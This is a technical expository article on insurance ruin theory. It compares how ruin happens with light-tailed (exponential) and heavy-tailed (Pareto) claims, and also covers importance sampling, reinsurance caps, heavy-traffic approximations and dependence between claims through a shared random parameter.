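For the exponential insurer, both the claim rate and the mean claim rise from 1 to 1.2. A claim of size 10 becomes 4.4 times as common, though it is still rare. The insurer now pays 1.44 per unit of time and collects 1.2, so its surplus falls by 0.24 per unit of time instead of rising by 0.2.

So far this covers only one cycle. Asmussen, in *Conditioned Limit Theorems Relating a Random Walk to its Associate*, extends it to the whole path. Over $n$ cycles the factors multiply to $e^{RS_n}$, and at ruin $S_n = u + Y$, where $Y$ is the deficit. Dividing by this product takes us back from tilted to original probabilities. For any event $A$ that depends only on what happens up to ruin,

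$$P(A,\;T<\infty) = e^{-Ru}\;\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[e^{-RY};\,A\big],$$

where $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average when all claims and waiting times follow the tilted distributions. The starting capital appears only in the factor in front, which cancels when we condition on ruin. What remains is a correction for the deficit, and this is too small to affect long-run averages. Asmussen concludes that if ruin occurs from a large starting capital, the sizes of all the claims up to that point are distributed almost exactly like tilted claims.

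When claims are exponential, the deficit at ruin doesn't depend on the earlier path. The tilted process then describes the path up to ruin exactly at any level of capital, and only the deficit needs a correction.

### A run of bad claims

With capital of 50, the exponential insurer's ruin takes 213 units of time on average and involves 256 claims. The largest of these claims is typically about 7, so no single claim comes close to using up the capital. The last claim averages 3.2, which is larger than a typical claim, but the earlier claims have already reduced the surplus to an average of 2.2. The deficit after the last claim averages 1.

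Griffin (2016), in *Sample Path Behavior of a Lévy Insurance Risk Process Approaching Ruin*, attributes ruin in this regime to a build-up of small claims. He also gives the limiting distribution of the lowest surplus before ruin. For the exponential insurer, that distribution is exponential with mean 1.2, so the surplus has usually fallen to within about one claim of ruin beforehand.

The claims become both more frequent and larger because either change alone would have to be much more extreme. For large capital $u$, the probability of ruin from both changes together falls like $e^{-0.17u}$, compared with $e^{-0.35u}$ for ruin from ordinary-sized claims that arrive unusually often and $e^{-0.31u}$ for ruin from unusually large claims that arrive at the ordinary rate.

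The time to ruin varies a lot. Asmussen shows that it is approximately normal for large capital $u$, with mean $u/\kappa'(R)$ and variance $u\,\kappa''(R)/\kappa'(R)^3$, where $\kappa$ is the function whose positive root is $R$. For the exponential insurer with capital of 50, these formulas give a mean of 208 and a standard deviation of 112. The true distribution is skewed, and roughly 80% of ruins take between 100 and 360 units of time.

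As the surplus falls toward ruin, it fluctuates around a straight line. Asmussen proves that these deviations behave like a Brownian bridge, a random path fixed at both ends. Halfway to ruin, the exponential insurer's surplus averages about 25, with a standard deviation of about 13. The deviations become small relative to the starting capital $u$ as $u$ grows, so the decline from a very large $u$ would look nearly straight.

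Multiplying the normal distribution by Cramér's estimate approximates the probability of ruin within a finite time. This works well near the typical time of ruin but badly for early ruin. For ruin within 50 units of time it gives 16 in a million, which is above the upper bound of 8.5 in a million proved by the martingale argument. In *Approximations for the Probability of Ruin Within Finite Time*, Asmussen (1982) compared several approximations with exact values for exponential claims and found that a refined Brownian approximation fit remarkably well in the cases that matter most to insurers.

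### One large claim

*Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk* (Asmussen and Klüppelberg, 1996) confirmed researchers' long-held belief that, when claims are subexponential, ruin results from "one big jump", meaning a single large claim. Until that claim arrives, the surplus behaves as it normally would.

Their limit theorem, which Goldie and Klüppelberg also state, measures everything in units of

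$$a(u) = \mathbb{E}[X-u \mid X>u],$$

the expected excess of a claim over $u$. Let $V$ be the amount by which the surplus just before ruin exceeds the starting capital. For claims with a Pareto-type tail of index $\alpha$,

$$P\big(V > a(u)x,\; Y > a(u)y \mid T<\infty\big) \to \left(1+\frac{x+y}{\alpha-1}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)} .$$

For lognormal claims and Weibull claims with $\beta<1$, the limit is $e^{-(x+y)}$. In both cases, $V/T$ tends to $c-\lambda\mu$, the insurer's ordinary average profit per unit of time.

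We can derive the Pareto insurer's version by extending Zachary's argument for the ruin estimate. If the surplus has grown at its usual rate, a claim at time $t$ leaves a deficit above $y$ only if it exceeds $u+0.2t+y$. Adding up the probabilities of such claims over all times at which the surplus has risen by more than $v$, and dividing by the total probability of ruin, gives

$$P(V>v,\;Y>y \mid T<\infty) \approx \left(\frac{51.5}{51.5+v+y}\right)^{1.5}$$

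for a starting capital of 50.

According to this approximation, the median time to ruin is about 150 units. Just before the last claim, the surplus has typically risen by about 30, to 80. The median deficit at ruin is also about 30, and the median size of the last claim is about 120. Times to ruin vary much more than for the exponential insurer, with 10% of ruins happening within 19 units and another 10% taking more than 940.

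Ruin can therefore come early for the Pareto insurer. Under the approximation, 23% of its ruins happen within the first 50 units of time. Ruin takes longer for the exponential insurer because it comes from a long run of bad claims, and the bound on finite-time ruin implies that at most about 4% of its ruins happen that early.

The deficit also tends to be larger when ruin comes later. If the surplus hasn't risen, the median deficit is about 16. If it has risen by 100, only a claim above 150 can cause ruin, and the median deficit is about 48. Extra capital makes ruin less likely but increases the deficit when ruin does occur.

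How fast the deficit grows with the starting capital depends on the claim distribution. For Pareto-type claims, $a(u)$ is proportional to $u$ when $u$ is large, so the deficit is comparable with the starting capital. For Weibull claims with tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, $a(u)$ is $2(\sqrt u+1)$, which is 16 at a capital of 50 and 202 at a capital of 10,000. The deficit grows without limit, but it becomes a shrinking fraction of the capital.

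### The limit theorem at a capital of 50

These figures come from a theorem that applies when capital is very large. At a capital of 50, the corresponding estimate of the ruin probability is less than half the true value, so the description of the path to ruin may also be inaccurate.

We can check part of it exactly. Before ruin, the expected time that the surplus spends near any level above its starting point is $(1-\psi(u))/(c-\lambda\mu)$ per unit of surplus. Multiplying this by the rate of claims large enough to cause ruin from that level, and adding up over all levels above $u$, gives

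$$P(\text{ruin from a surplus above } u) = \frac{1-\psi(u)}{\theta}\,\bar F_I(u) .$$

Dividing by $\psi(u)$ gives the share of ruins in which the surplus is above its starting level just before the claim that causes ruin. For the Pareto insurer, this share is 42% with starting capital of 50, 58% with 100, 91% with 500 and 95% with 1,000.

Similar calculations give the other exact figures in the table:

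| Ruin with starting capital of 50 | Exponential insurer | Pareto insurer, limit theorem | Pareto insurer, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to ruin | 213 | 515 | 380 |
| Average change in surplus per unit of time before the last claim | Falls by about 0.24 | Rises by 0.2 | Varies |
| Median surplus just before the last claim | 1.8 | 80 | 39 |
| Median size of the last claim | 2.9 | 120 | 54 |
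| Median deficit | 0.7 | 30 | 9 |
| What the surplus record shows beforehand | A long decline | Ordinary growth | Ordinary growth or earlier losses |

The median deficit at this capital is 9, far below the 30 given by the limit theorem. The Pareto insurer's last claim is still far larger than the exponential insurer's. About half of the Pareto insurer's last claims exceed 50, compared with only one in 6,900 of its ordinary claims.

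The other ruins often take more than one step. A large claim may use up most of the capital without causing ruin, leaving the insurer vulnerable to claims it could otherwise have paid. The claim that then causes ruin is moderate, and so is the deficit. Goldie and Klüppelberg describe a similar effect in queues, where a very long service time pushes the workload above a high level, and smaller "aftershocks" push it back above that level as it declines. In a queue with the same rates as the two insurers and Pareto service times, one in six upward crossings of a very high level is a huge jump from a normal workload, and the other five are aftershocks, which start just below the level.

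### Whether ruin comes with a warning

In the limit of large initial capital, ruin under heavy-tailed losses comes without warning in the surplus. Until the last claim, the path looks like any other path of the same insurer, so nobody could use it to predict when that claim will come. At a capital of 50, this is only partly true, because many ruins follow earlier losses.

A falling surplus can serve as a warning for both insurers. Since the process starts afresh after each claim, the ruin probability depends only on the current surplus:

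| Current surplus | Ruin probability, exponential insurer | Ruin probability, Pareto insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 5.7% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 16% |
| 10 | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 36% | 51% |

When the surplus falls from 50 to 10, ruin becomes almost 800 times as likely for the exponential insurer but only about six times as likely for the Pareto insurer. The surplus is therefore much more informative about the exponential insurer's risk. Even so, an alarm that goes off when the exponential insurer's surplus first drops below 25 would be followed by ruin only about once in 65 times. Ruin does not become more likely than not until the surplus is down to about 3.

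For the exponential insurer, the alarm goes off before practically every ruin, on average 104 time units ahead, which leaves time to raise premiums or find more capital. In about 59% of the Pareto insurer's ruins, the surplus is still above 25 just before the claim that causes ruin.

An insurer can find a different kind of warning in its past claims. Among 150 claims, the Pareto insurer has a 60% chance of seeing at least one above 10, compared with 0.7% for the exponential insurer. An insurer that looks only at its surplus could miss this evidence, especially if its business is growing. The insurer can infer from such claims that the tail is heavier than exponential, but not when a ruinous claim will come. They are also little direct evidence about claims above 50, which the insurer will probably not have seen.

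In the light-tailed case, the claims record can be misleading in the opposite direction. On a path to ruin, the exponential insurer receives about 256 claims instead of the expected 213, and they are 20% larger than usual. In the model the underlying risk has not changed and the insurer has been unlucky, but an actuary looking at this record would probably conclude that claims had become more frequent and more severe. For a real insurer, that conclusion would often be the more plausible one, because bad luck of this kind has a probability of only 1 in 5,000.

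Dependence between claims can also make a single shock look like a gradual decline. Glynn considers claims that each equal a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the previous claim plus a new heavy-tailed amount. A large claim of size $\gamma$ then leads to further claims of about $\beta\gamma$, $\beta^2\gamma$ and so on, for a total of about $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ including the first. If $\beta = 0.9$, a claim of 10 eventually costs about 100. The surplus falls over many claims, so the insurer has some time to react, but almost all of the loss comes from one event.

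### Simulating ruin

Knowing what ruinous paths look like also helps us estimate ruin probabilities by simulation. Glynn points out that in a direct simulation of the original process, runs without ruin never end. Ruin is also so rare that, for the exponential insurer with capital of 50, a relative standard error of 1% would require about 50 million runs.

Importance sampling avoids this by simulating a process in which ruin is more common and then correcting for the change. Asmussen (1983), in *Conjugate Distributions and Variance Reduction in Ruin Probability Simulation*, used tilted distributions to do this for ruin within a fixed time. For ultimate ruin, we simulate tilted claims and waiting times until ruin occurs, which is certain under the tilted distributions. Each run contributes $e^{-R(u+Y)}$, and the average over all runs estimates $\psi(u)$. Only the deficit $Y$ varies between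 runs, so the estimates vary little. For the exponential insurer, about 290 runs give a relative standard error of 1%, whatever the starting capital.

This method can't work for the Pareto insurer, because the tilted weights $e^{hx}f(x)$ have an infinite total for every positive $h$.

The reweighting factor $\psi(u-z)/\psi(u)$ from the start of this section still makes sense. If we knew it exactly, we could simulate the path to ruin perfectly, but then we would already know the ruin probability. Glynn describes a method he and Blanchet published in 2008 that replaces the unknown ruin probabilities in this factor with their large-capital estimates. The weights then depend on the current surplus, so the simulated process can behave normally most of the time and occasionally produce a claim large enough to cause ruin. Glynn reports that the method is asymptotically optimal in a certain sense.

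Tzaninis and Bozikas (2026), in *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model*, take a different approach. They identify every way of reweighting claims and waiting times that keeps both independent and identically distributed and makes ruin certain, subject to their means staying finite. Each corresponds to a pair of functions $\gamma$ and $\delta$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma(X)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta(W)}\big] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[Xe^{\gamma(X)}\big] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}\big[We^{\delta(W)}\big].$$

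The two equalities ensure that the weighted distributions are still probability distributions. The inequality means that expected claims are at least as large as premiums under the new distributions. If $N$ is the number of claims up to ruin, the ruin probability is then

$$\psi(u) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\gamma(X_k)+\delta(W_k)\big)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average under the new distributions. Exponential tilting is the special case in which $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are straight lines with suitable slopes. Other choices don't need exponential moments, and the result also covers Sparre Andersen's model.

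One choice weights claims by a factor that grows linearly with their size and increases the claim rate accordingly. It requires Poisson arrivals and a finite claim variance. Another, hazard-rate twisting, multiplies the hazard rate by a constant, which for Pareto claims changes only the tail index. Lowering the Pareto insurer's index from 2.5 to 2.25 raises its mean claim to 1.2, just enough to make ruin certain.

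These methods become less precise as capital grows. Tzaninis and Bozikas tested hazard-rate twisting on Pareto claims with index 2.5 and a safety loading of 0.5, using 100,000 runs. The relative standard error was 0.1% with no starting capital, 2.2% with 100 and 14% with 250. Different parameters reduced the 14% to 5.8%, and Tzaninis and Bozikas suggest that the best parameters depend on the starting capital.

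They attribute similar errors in another of their examples mainly to the claims having only a limited number of finite moments. The errors probably also arise because their method keeps claims identically distributed throughout each run. The simulated insurer then breaks even at best, and otherwise loses money on average, from the first claim, whereas a real insurer with Pareto claims typically makes a profit until one huge claim arrives. Many simulated paths therefore contribute little to the true ruin probability, and the estimate depends heavily on the few that resemble real ruin.

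## Cases between the two regimes

A long run of bad claims ruins an insurer with exponential claims, while one large claim often ruins an insurer with Pareto claims. But whether the tail is light or heavy does not always determine whether ruin is slow or sudden. Some light-tailed claims cause ruin only through one very large claim, and heavy-tailed claims can cause it through a slow accumulation of losses if the safety loading is small. If an insurer caps its claims, ruin may take several large ones.

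### Light-tailed claims and a single large loss

Suppose that each of the Pareto insurer's policies has a random payment limit, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 50, and that the insurer pays the claim or the limit, whichever is smaller. The payments have tail

$$\bar F(x) = \left(\frac{1.5}{1.5+x}\right)^{2.5} e^{-x/50}.$$

The payments are light-tailed because $m(h)$ is finite for every $h$ up to and including $h_c = 1/50$. Their mean is 0.955, and the insurer still charges premiums at rate 1.2.

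Lundberg's equation nevertheless has no positive root. At $h_c$ the exponential factors cancel, and what remains is the area under the original Pareto tail, which is 1:

$$m(h_c)-1 = h_c\int_0^\infty e^{h_cx}\bar F(x)\,dx = h_c .$$

Therefore $\kappa(h_c) = h_c(1-1.2) = -0.004$. The function $\kappa$ is negative on $(0, h_c]$ and infinite beyond $h_c$, so it has no positive root.

These payments belong to a class that Klüppelberg and colleagues study, the convolution-equivalent distributions. For some $h_c > 0$, they satisfy

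$$\frac{\bar F(x-y)}{\bar F(x)} \to e^{h_cy} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(X_1+X_2>x)}{\bar F(x)} \to 2m(h_c) < \infty .$$

If $h_c$ were 0, these would be the conditions for a long tail and for subexponentiality. Exponential claims satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the sum of two claims exceeds $x$ about $x$ times as often as a single claim does. Tails that fall like $x^{-p}e^{-h_cx}$ with $p>1$ satisfy both.

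A convolution-equivalent claim distribution can still have an adjustment coefficient. One example is the density proportional to $e^{-x}/(1+x^2)$, which we used earlier to illustrate a light tail with one dominant claim. With these claims, $\kappa(h_c)$ is negative only if the safety loading exceeds about 176%. At any lower loading, an adjustment coefficient exists, and ruin comes from a run of bad claims.

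When there is no root, we can find the ruin probability from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, much as for subexponential claims. Let $\delta = \mathbb{E}[e^{h_cL}]$, where $L$ is the size of a record. The probability that $n$ records add up to more than $u$ is then close to $n\,\delta^{n-1}\bar F_I(u)$. One record is very large, and each of the others multiplies the probability by $\delta$ because it reduces the size that the large one has to reach. Summing over $n$ gives

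$$\psi(u) \sim \frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{(1-\rho\delta)^2}\,\bar F_I(u).$$

Here Lundberg's equation has no root exactly when $\rho\delta < 1$. For the insurer with random limits, the ruin probability decays like $u^{-2.5}e^{-u/50}$, which is nearly exponential.

The path to ruin is quite different from that of an insurer with exponential claims. Griffin describes the path in the limit of large capital, where one large claim takes the surplus from near its starting level to near zero. This claim may cause ruin itself, or it may leave the insurer with so little capital that ordinary fluctuations in claims can cause it.

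The time until the large claim doesn't depend on the starting capital. To cause ruin, a claim at time $t$ has to exceed $u - D(t)$, where $D(t)$ is the net loss so far. The probability of this is close to $e^{h_cD(t)}\bar F(u)$, and its average is proportional to $e^{\kappa(h_c)t}$. The wait for the large claim is therefore exponential with mean $1/0.004 = 250$, whereas the typical time to ruin for both the exponential and the Pareto insurer grows in proportion to capital. The factor $e^{h_cD(t)}$ also gives more weight to larger losses, so losses before the large claim are slightly worse than usual and the surplus rises by 0.14 per unit of time instead of 0.245.

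*Asymptotic Distributions of the Overshoot and Undershoots* (Griffin, Maller and van Schaik, 2011) gives formulas for the surplus just before ruin and the deficit just after it. The formulas imply that the large claim itself causes 82% of this insurer's ruins, and that in those cases the deficit averages 50 regardless of the insurer's starting capital.

Changing the premium can move the insurer from one regime to the other. Any premium rate above 0.955 satisfies the net profit condition, but $\kappa(h_c) = h_c(1-c)$ is negative only if the rate exceeds 1. Between 0.955 and 1, the insurer has an adjustment coefficient and ruin comes from accumulated losses. The change at 1 is gradual. At a premium rate of 1.01, the wait for the large claim averages 5,000 units of time, and that claim itself causes only 18% of ruins. Griffin and colleagues find that the limiting distribution of the deficit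 also changes continuously across such a boundary. It could therefore be hard to tell which regime an insurer was in from deficits alone.

In this example, the limiting formula for $\psi(u)$ comes within about 10% of the true value only when capital exceeds about 750, where the ruin probability is below 1 in 50 billion. When capital is far below 50, the random limits rarely matter, and the insurer behaves much like the original Pareto insurer.

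### Heavy tails and a thin safety loading

With a small safety loading, many records occur before the net loss reaches its highest point. The Pareto insurer has five on average at a loading of 20% but 50 at a loading of 2%. Their number varies a lot, and an unusually large number of ordinary records can exhaust the capital without any exceptional claim. If $\ell = \mathbb{E}[X^2]/(2\mu)$ is the average record size, it takes about $u/\ell$ records, and the chance of having that many is about $\rho^{u/\ell}$. For a small loading this is close to

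$$e^{-(1-\rho)u/\ell}.$$

Queueing theorists know this as Kingman's heavy-traffic approximation. It is the Brownian approximation from the discussion of the adjustment coefficient, with $1-\rho = \theta/(1+\theta)$ in place of $\theta$. When claims have a power-law tail, this approximation still decays exponentially, but the single-claim estimate $\bar F_I(u)/\theta$ decays like a power of $u$, so the single-claim estimate is larger when capital is high enough.

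Olvera-Cravioto, Blanchet and Glynn (2011), in *On the Transition from Heavy Traffic to Heavy Tails*, located the transition for Poisson arrivals and regularly varying claims with tail index $\alpha > 2$. Define

$$u^* = (\alpha-2)\,\ell\;\frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho} .$$

As the loading tends to zero, the relative error of the exponential approximation vanishes for all capital up to 90% of $u^*$, and the relative error of the single-claim estimate vanishes for all capital above 110% of $u^*$. The same holds if 90% is replaced by any fixed percentage below 100%, and 110% by any fixed percentage above it.

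The threshold comes from setting the two approximations equal and taking logarithms. Ignoring constants, this gives

$$\frac{(1-\rho)u}{\ell} \approx (\alpha-1)\ln u - \ln\frac{1}{1-\rho} .$$

If the loading is tiny, $u$ is roughly $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ times a much smaller factor, so $\ln u$ is close to $\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. Replacing $\ln u$ with $\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ gives $u^*$.

For the Pareto insurer, $\ell = 3$ and $\alpha = 2.5$, so $u^*$ is about 16 at a loading of 20% and about 301 at 2%. Glynn's version uses the average profit per unit of time instead of $1-\rho$ and gives thresholds of about 12 and 293. The two versions agree in the limit.

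At realistic loadings, however, both versions put the transition at far too low a capital. The two approximations cross at a capital of about 78 with a loading of 20%, and at about 860 with a loading of 2%. At a capital of 300 and a loading of 2%, the exponential approximation is still eight times the single-claim estimate. The terms dropped from the calculation become negligible very slowly as the loading falls, and even at a loading of 0.01% the formula gives only about half of the true crossing point. Comparing the two approximations directly is therefore better than relying on $u^*$.

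Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues also give formulas that work on both sides of the transition. The simpler one is

$$\psi(u) \approx \rho^{u/\ell} + \frac{1}{\theta}\left[1-\rho^{u/\ell}\left(1+\frac{(1-\rho)u}{\ell}\right)\right]\bar F_I(u).$$

The first term covers ruin from a large number of ordinary records, and the second covers ruin from one exceptional record when there are fewer of them. For the Pareto insurer with its usual loading of 20%, the approximations compare as follows:

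| Starting capital | Exponential approximation | Single-claim estimate | Combined formula | Exact ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 6.7% | 25% | 16% |
| 50 | 6.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 0.90% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 500 | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.082% | 0.082% | 0.090% |

The exponential approximation is much closer than the single-claim estimate at a capital of 50, but the single-claim estimate is much closer at 100. This fits the exact calculations of the path to ruin, which showed that many of the Pareto insurer's ruins at a capital of 50 follow earlier losses. A loading of 20% is too large for any of these formulas to be very accurate, but the combined formula is never off by more than about 60% in the table.

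If we hold capital at 100 and vary the loading, the two approximations for the Pareto insurer cross at a loading of about 15%. Below that, accumulated losses are the main danger, and raising premiums greatly reduces the ruin probability. Well above it, ruin comes mainly from single large claims, and raising premiums helps much less.

For Weibull claims with tail $e^{-x^\beta}$ and $\beta<1$, accumulation dominates over a much wider range. The exponential approximation has an exponent proportional to $\theta u$, and the single-claim estimate has one of about $u^\beta$, so the two estimates cross when $u$ is of order $\theta^{-1/(1-\beta)}$. Glynn gives a threshold of this form. If $\beta = 1/2$, halving the loading quadruples the threshold, and as $\beta$ approaches 1, the exponent $1/(1-\beta)$ grows without bound. The simple exponential approximation can fail below the threshold, leaving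 a range where neither formula holds. Glynn covers this range by adding correction terms that depend on higher moments of the claims.

Light-tailed claims have no such transition. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues show that, as the loading tends to zero, $e^{-Ru}$ becomes accurate at every level of capital.

### Capping each claim

An insurer can remove its largest losses by buying reinsurance, in which another insurer pays the part of each claim above a cap. Capped claims always have an adjustment coefficient if the insurer still makes a profit on average.

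Suppose the Pareto insurer buys a cap of 5 at its expected cost. The expected payments above 5 are $\int_5^\infty \bar F(x)\,dx = 0.111$ per unit of time, so the insurer keeps premiums of 1.089 and faces expected claims of 0.889. Its average profit is still 0.2. Lundberg's equation becomes

$$\int_0^5 e^{Rx}\bar F(x)\,dx = 1.089,$$

and its solution is $R = 0.163$. At a capital of 50, Lundberg's bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with an exact ruin probability of 5.7% without the cap. By passing on 11% of its expected claims, the insurer makes ruin almost 200 times less likely, or better.

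Reinsurers also need to make a profit, so they charge more than the expected cost. The last column of this table shows what happens if the reinsurer charges twice as much:

| Cap on each claim | Share of expected claims passed on | $R$ at expected cost | Bound at capital of 50, expected cost | Bound at capital of 50, double cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 0.163 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 0.110 | 0.41% | 1.2% |
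| 20 | 1.8% | 0.081 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

At expected cost, a lower cap is always better, because it removes risk without reducing the average profit. At double the expected cost, a cap of 5 uses up more than half the insurer's profit, and a cap of 10 gives a better bound.

The exponential insurer gains little from the same arrangement. A cap of 5 at expected cost raises its adjustment coefficient only from 0.167 to 0.176, since few of its claims exceed 5 and ruin doesn't depend on them. With the cap, the two insurers have similar adjustment coefficients, although the Pareto insurer has none without it.

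As the cap rises, $R$ falls toward zero. Janssen and Zwart (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Fuk–Nagaev Inequalities*, ask how fast it falls. They show that if the net loss per claim has a finite moment of order $k > 1$, then for every large enough cap $y$ the adjustment coefficient is at least $(k-1)\ln(y)/y$. Lundberg's inequality then gives

$$\psi(u) \le y^{-(k-1)u/y}.$$

For claims with tail index $\alpha$, any $k$ below $\alpha$ will do. The expression has a simple interpretation, because $y^{-(\alpha-1)}$ is roughly how the uncapped ruin probability would depend on a capital of $y$. To lose $u$ in pieces of at most $y$, the insurer needs about $u/y$ such disasters, and their probabilities multiply. For lognormal claims and Weibull claims with $\beta < 1$, Janssen and Zwart prove a sharper bound with the same structure,

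$$\psi(u) \le \left(\frac{y\,P(Z>y)}{\eta\,|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}\right)^{u/y},$$

where $Z$ is the uncapped net loss over one cycle and $\eta$ can be any number below 1, again provided the cap is large enough.

Janssen and Zwart give explicit formulas for how large the cap must be. For the Pareto insurer with $k = 2$, the formula guarantees the first bound only for caps above roughly 10³² times the mean claim. Much smaller caps may well be enough, but a cap of 50 is too small, because the bound requires an adjustment coefficient of at least 0.078 and the true value is about 0.06. For ordinary caps, it is better to solve Lundberg's equation numerically, as in the table. The explicit bounds are more useful for studying what happens when the cap and the capital grow together.

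### Ruin by several large claims

Suppose that the cap is a fixed fraction $b$ of the starting capital, so a better-capitalized insurer also keeps larger claims. If the cap is 40% of capital, two claims can't exhaust the capital but three can. Janssen and Zwart prove that, for claims with a Pareto-type tail and $1/b$ not a whole number, the ruin probability falls like

$$u^{-(\alpha-1)\lceil 1/b\rceil},$$

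up to a slowly varying factor, where $\lceil 1/b\rceil$ is $1/b$ rounded up. This is the smallest number of capped claims that can add up to more than the capital. In their version the reinsurer pays the whole of any claim above the cap, and claims arrive at regular intervals, though they explain how to allow for random waiting times.

For the Pareto insurer with a cap of 40% of capital, the ruin probability falls like $u^{-4.5}$. Doubling both the capital and the cap therefore divides it by about 23, compared with 2.8 for doubling capital without a cap. Each of the three claims needed for ruin must exceed 20% of the capital, because the other two can cost at most 80%. Together the three cost at most $1.2u$, which exceeds the capital by $0.2u$. The insurer earns an average profit of 0.2 per unit of time, so the last claim has to arrive within about $u$ units of time, before profits have covered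 that difference. A cap above the starting capital still allows a single claim to cause ruin, so the exponent is the same as without a cap.

This follows a more general pattern. Rhee (2019), in *Understanding Rare but Catastrophic Events via Heavy-tailed Large Deviations*, presents a theorem he proved with Blanchet and Zwart about random walks whose steps have a power-law tail. Take a walk of $n$ steps, and measure both time and height in units of $n$. Its ordinary fluctuations then become negligible, and only jumps of order $n$ remain visible. Each of the $n$ steps has a chance of order $n^{-\alpha}$ of being such a jump, so the chance that one of them is has order $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If a rare event needs at least $J$ large jumps, its probability has order

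$$n^{-(\alpha-1)J} .$$

Given that the event happens, the path almost certainly has exactly $J$ large jumps and otherwise behaves as usual, because each additional large jump would make the path much less likely. Rhee regards the principle of a single big jump as a very special case of this result, with $J = 1$.

If very large steps can go in both directions, the most likely combination of upward and downward jumps that produces an event determines its probability. Rhee's example is a barrier option, a financial contract that pays only if an asset's price first falls below one level and later ends above another. A payout requires at least one large fall and one large rise.

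The general theorem covers a fixed period of time, so it doesn't rule out ruin much later. Janssen and Zwart use their explicit bound to show that late ruin is negligible in their reinsurance problem. The bound holds only for enormous caps, but it is useful here because the cap grows with the capital.

If the cap on each claim stays fixed while the insurer's initial capital grows, ruin takes more and more claims, and the path to ruin gradually comes to resemble that of an insurer with exponentially distributed claims.

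The case where $1/b$ is a whole number remains open. For example, if the cap is exactly half the starting capital, two claims at the cap would use up that capital but not the profits earned in the meantime. Ruin then also requires either an unusually high total of ordinary claims or a third large claim, and Janssen and Zwart say that existing theory can't determine which is more likely.

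## How light-tailed losses can produce heavy-tailed ruin

In the models so far, insurers know the distribution of their claims, claims are mostly independent, and reserves earn nothing or a fixed rate of interest. Real insurers have to estimate the claim distribution, they invest their reserves, and a single event can bring them many claims at once. Each of these can greatly weaken Lundberg's exponential bound, and some can invalidate it, even if every claim is exponentially distributed.

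### An unknown claim distribution

Suppose that claims are exponential with rate $\Theta$, so that the mean claim is $1/\Theta$, and that $\Theta$ is itself random, with a gamma distribution of shape 2.5 and rate 1.5. A claim then exceeds $x$ with probability

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\theta x} f_\Theta(\theta)\,d\theta = \left(\frac{1.5}{1.5+x}\right)^{2.5},$$

which is exactly the Pareto insurer's tail. If each claim has its own independent value of $\Theta$, this insurer is the Pareto insurer, and its ruin probability falls like $u^{-1.5}$. Its largest claims come from unusually small values of $\Theta$. For example, half of the claims above 50 come from exponential distributions with a mean of 24 or more. Ruin typically still comes from one large claim.

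In *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011) study the opposite case, in which a single value of $\Theta$ applies to every claim. Each claim has the same Pareto tail as before, but claims are no longer independent. If one claim exceeds a given level, the chance that the next one does too tends to $2^{-2.5}$, or about 18%, as the level rises, instead of zero.

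Given $\Theta = \theta$, the insurer has ordinary exponential claims, so we can average the exact formula over $\theta$. Write $\theta_0 = \lambda/c$, which is 5/6 here. If $\theta \le \theta_0$, the mean claim is at least 1.2 and ruin is certain. Therefore

$$\psi(u) = P(\Theta\le\theta_0) + \int_{\theta_0}^\infty \frac{\theta_0}{\theta}\,e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)u} f_\Theta(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The first term is 22.4%, and it doesn't depend on $u$. No amount of capital can bring the ruin probability below it.

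With no starting capital, ruin is less likely when claims share one value of $\Theta$, at 62% instead of 83%. A very small $\Theta$ can ruin the insurer only once, whereas independent claims expose every possible insurer to very large losses. But at a capital of 50, the ruin probability is 5.7% for the Pareto insurer and 23.2% with a shared value, which falls only to 22.4% at a capital of 1,000.

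The integral also falls slowly, because a value of $\theta$ slightly above $\theta_0$ leaves the insurer with a tiny profit and an adjustment coefficient of only $\theta-\theta_0$. Capital of $u$ gives little protection when this coefficient is below about $1/u$, which happens with probability about $f_\Theta(\theta_0)/u$. In this example, the ruin probability is therefore close to $0.224 + 0.45/u$. *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities* (Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel, 2013) shows that a wide class of models with a shared random parameter follows a rule of this form.

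Even if an insurer knew that its premiums were adequate, but knew nothing else about $\Theta$, its ruin probability with capital $u$ would be about $0.58/u$. At $u = 1{,}000$, this is about twice the Pareto insurer's.

The tail of a single claim's distribution is a poor guide to this kind of risk. In the earlier example of an insurer with a 1% chance of an unprofitable claim rate, every claim was exponentially distributed, but no amount of capital could bring the ruin probability below 1%.

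A shared parameter is a fairly general assumption. If every ordering of the claims is equally likely, a theorem of de Finetti and Bühlmann implies that they behave like independent claims from a distribution that was itself drawn at random. Albrecher and colleagues also suggest climate change and legal risk as sources of dependence between large claims.

### How long the parameter lasts

Between these extremes, $\Theta$ might change occasionally, perhaps because of new laws or construction methods. Suppose it takes a new independent value after every $k$ claims. The total of a block of $k$ claims then has the same tail index as a single Pareto claim, and the ruin probability still falls like $u^{-1.5}$, but with a constant factor that grows roughly like $k^{1.5}$. With very large capital, ruin is about 11 times as likely as for the Pareto insurer if $k=10$, and about 300 times as likely if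 $k=100$. Ruin typically comes from one block whose claims are all drawn from a distribution with an unusually high mean.

If $\Theta$ never changes, most ruin at high capital happens because the insurer's premiums never exceeded its expected claims, although the insurer believed they did. Among the cases where ruin is certain, the median value of the mean claim is 1.76. An insurer with that mean claim loses about 0.56 per unit of time and uses up capital of 50 in about 90 units, possibly without any unusual claim or run of bad luck.

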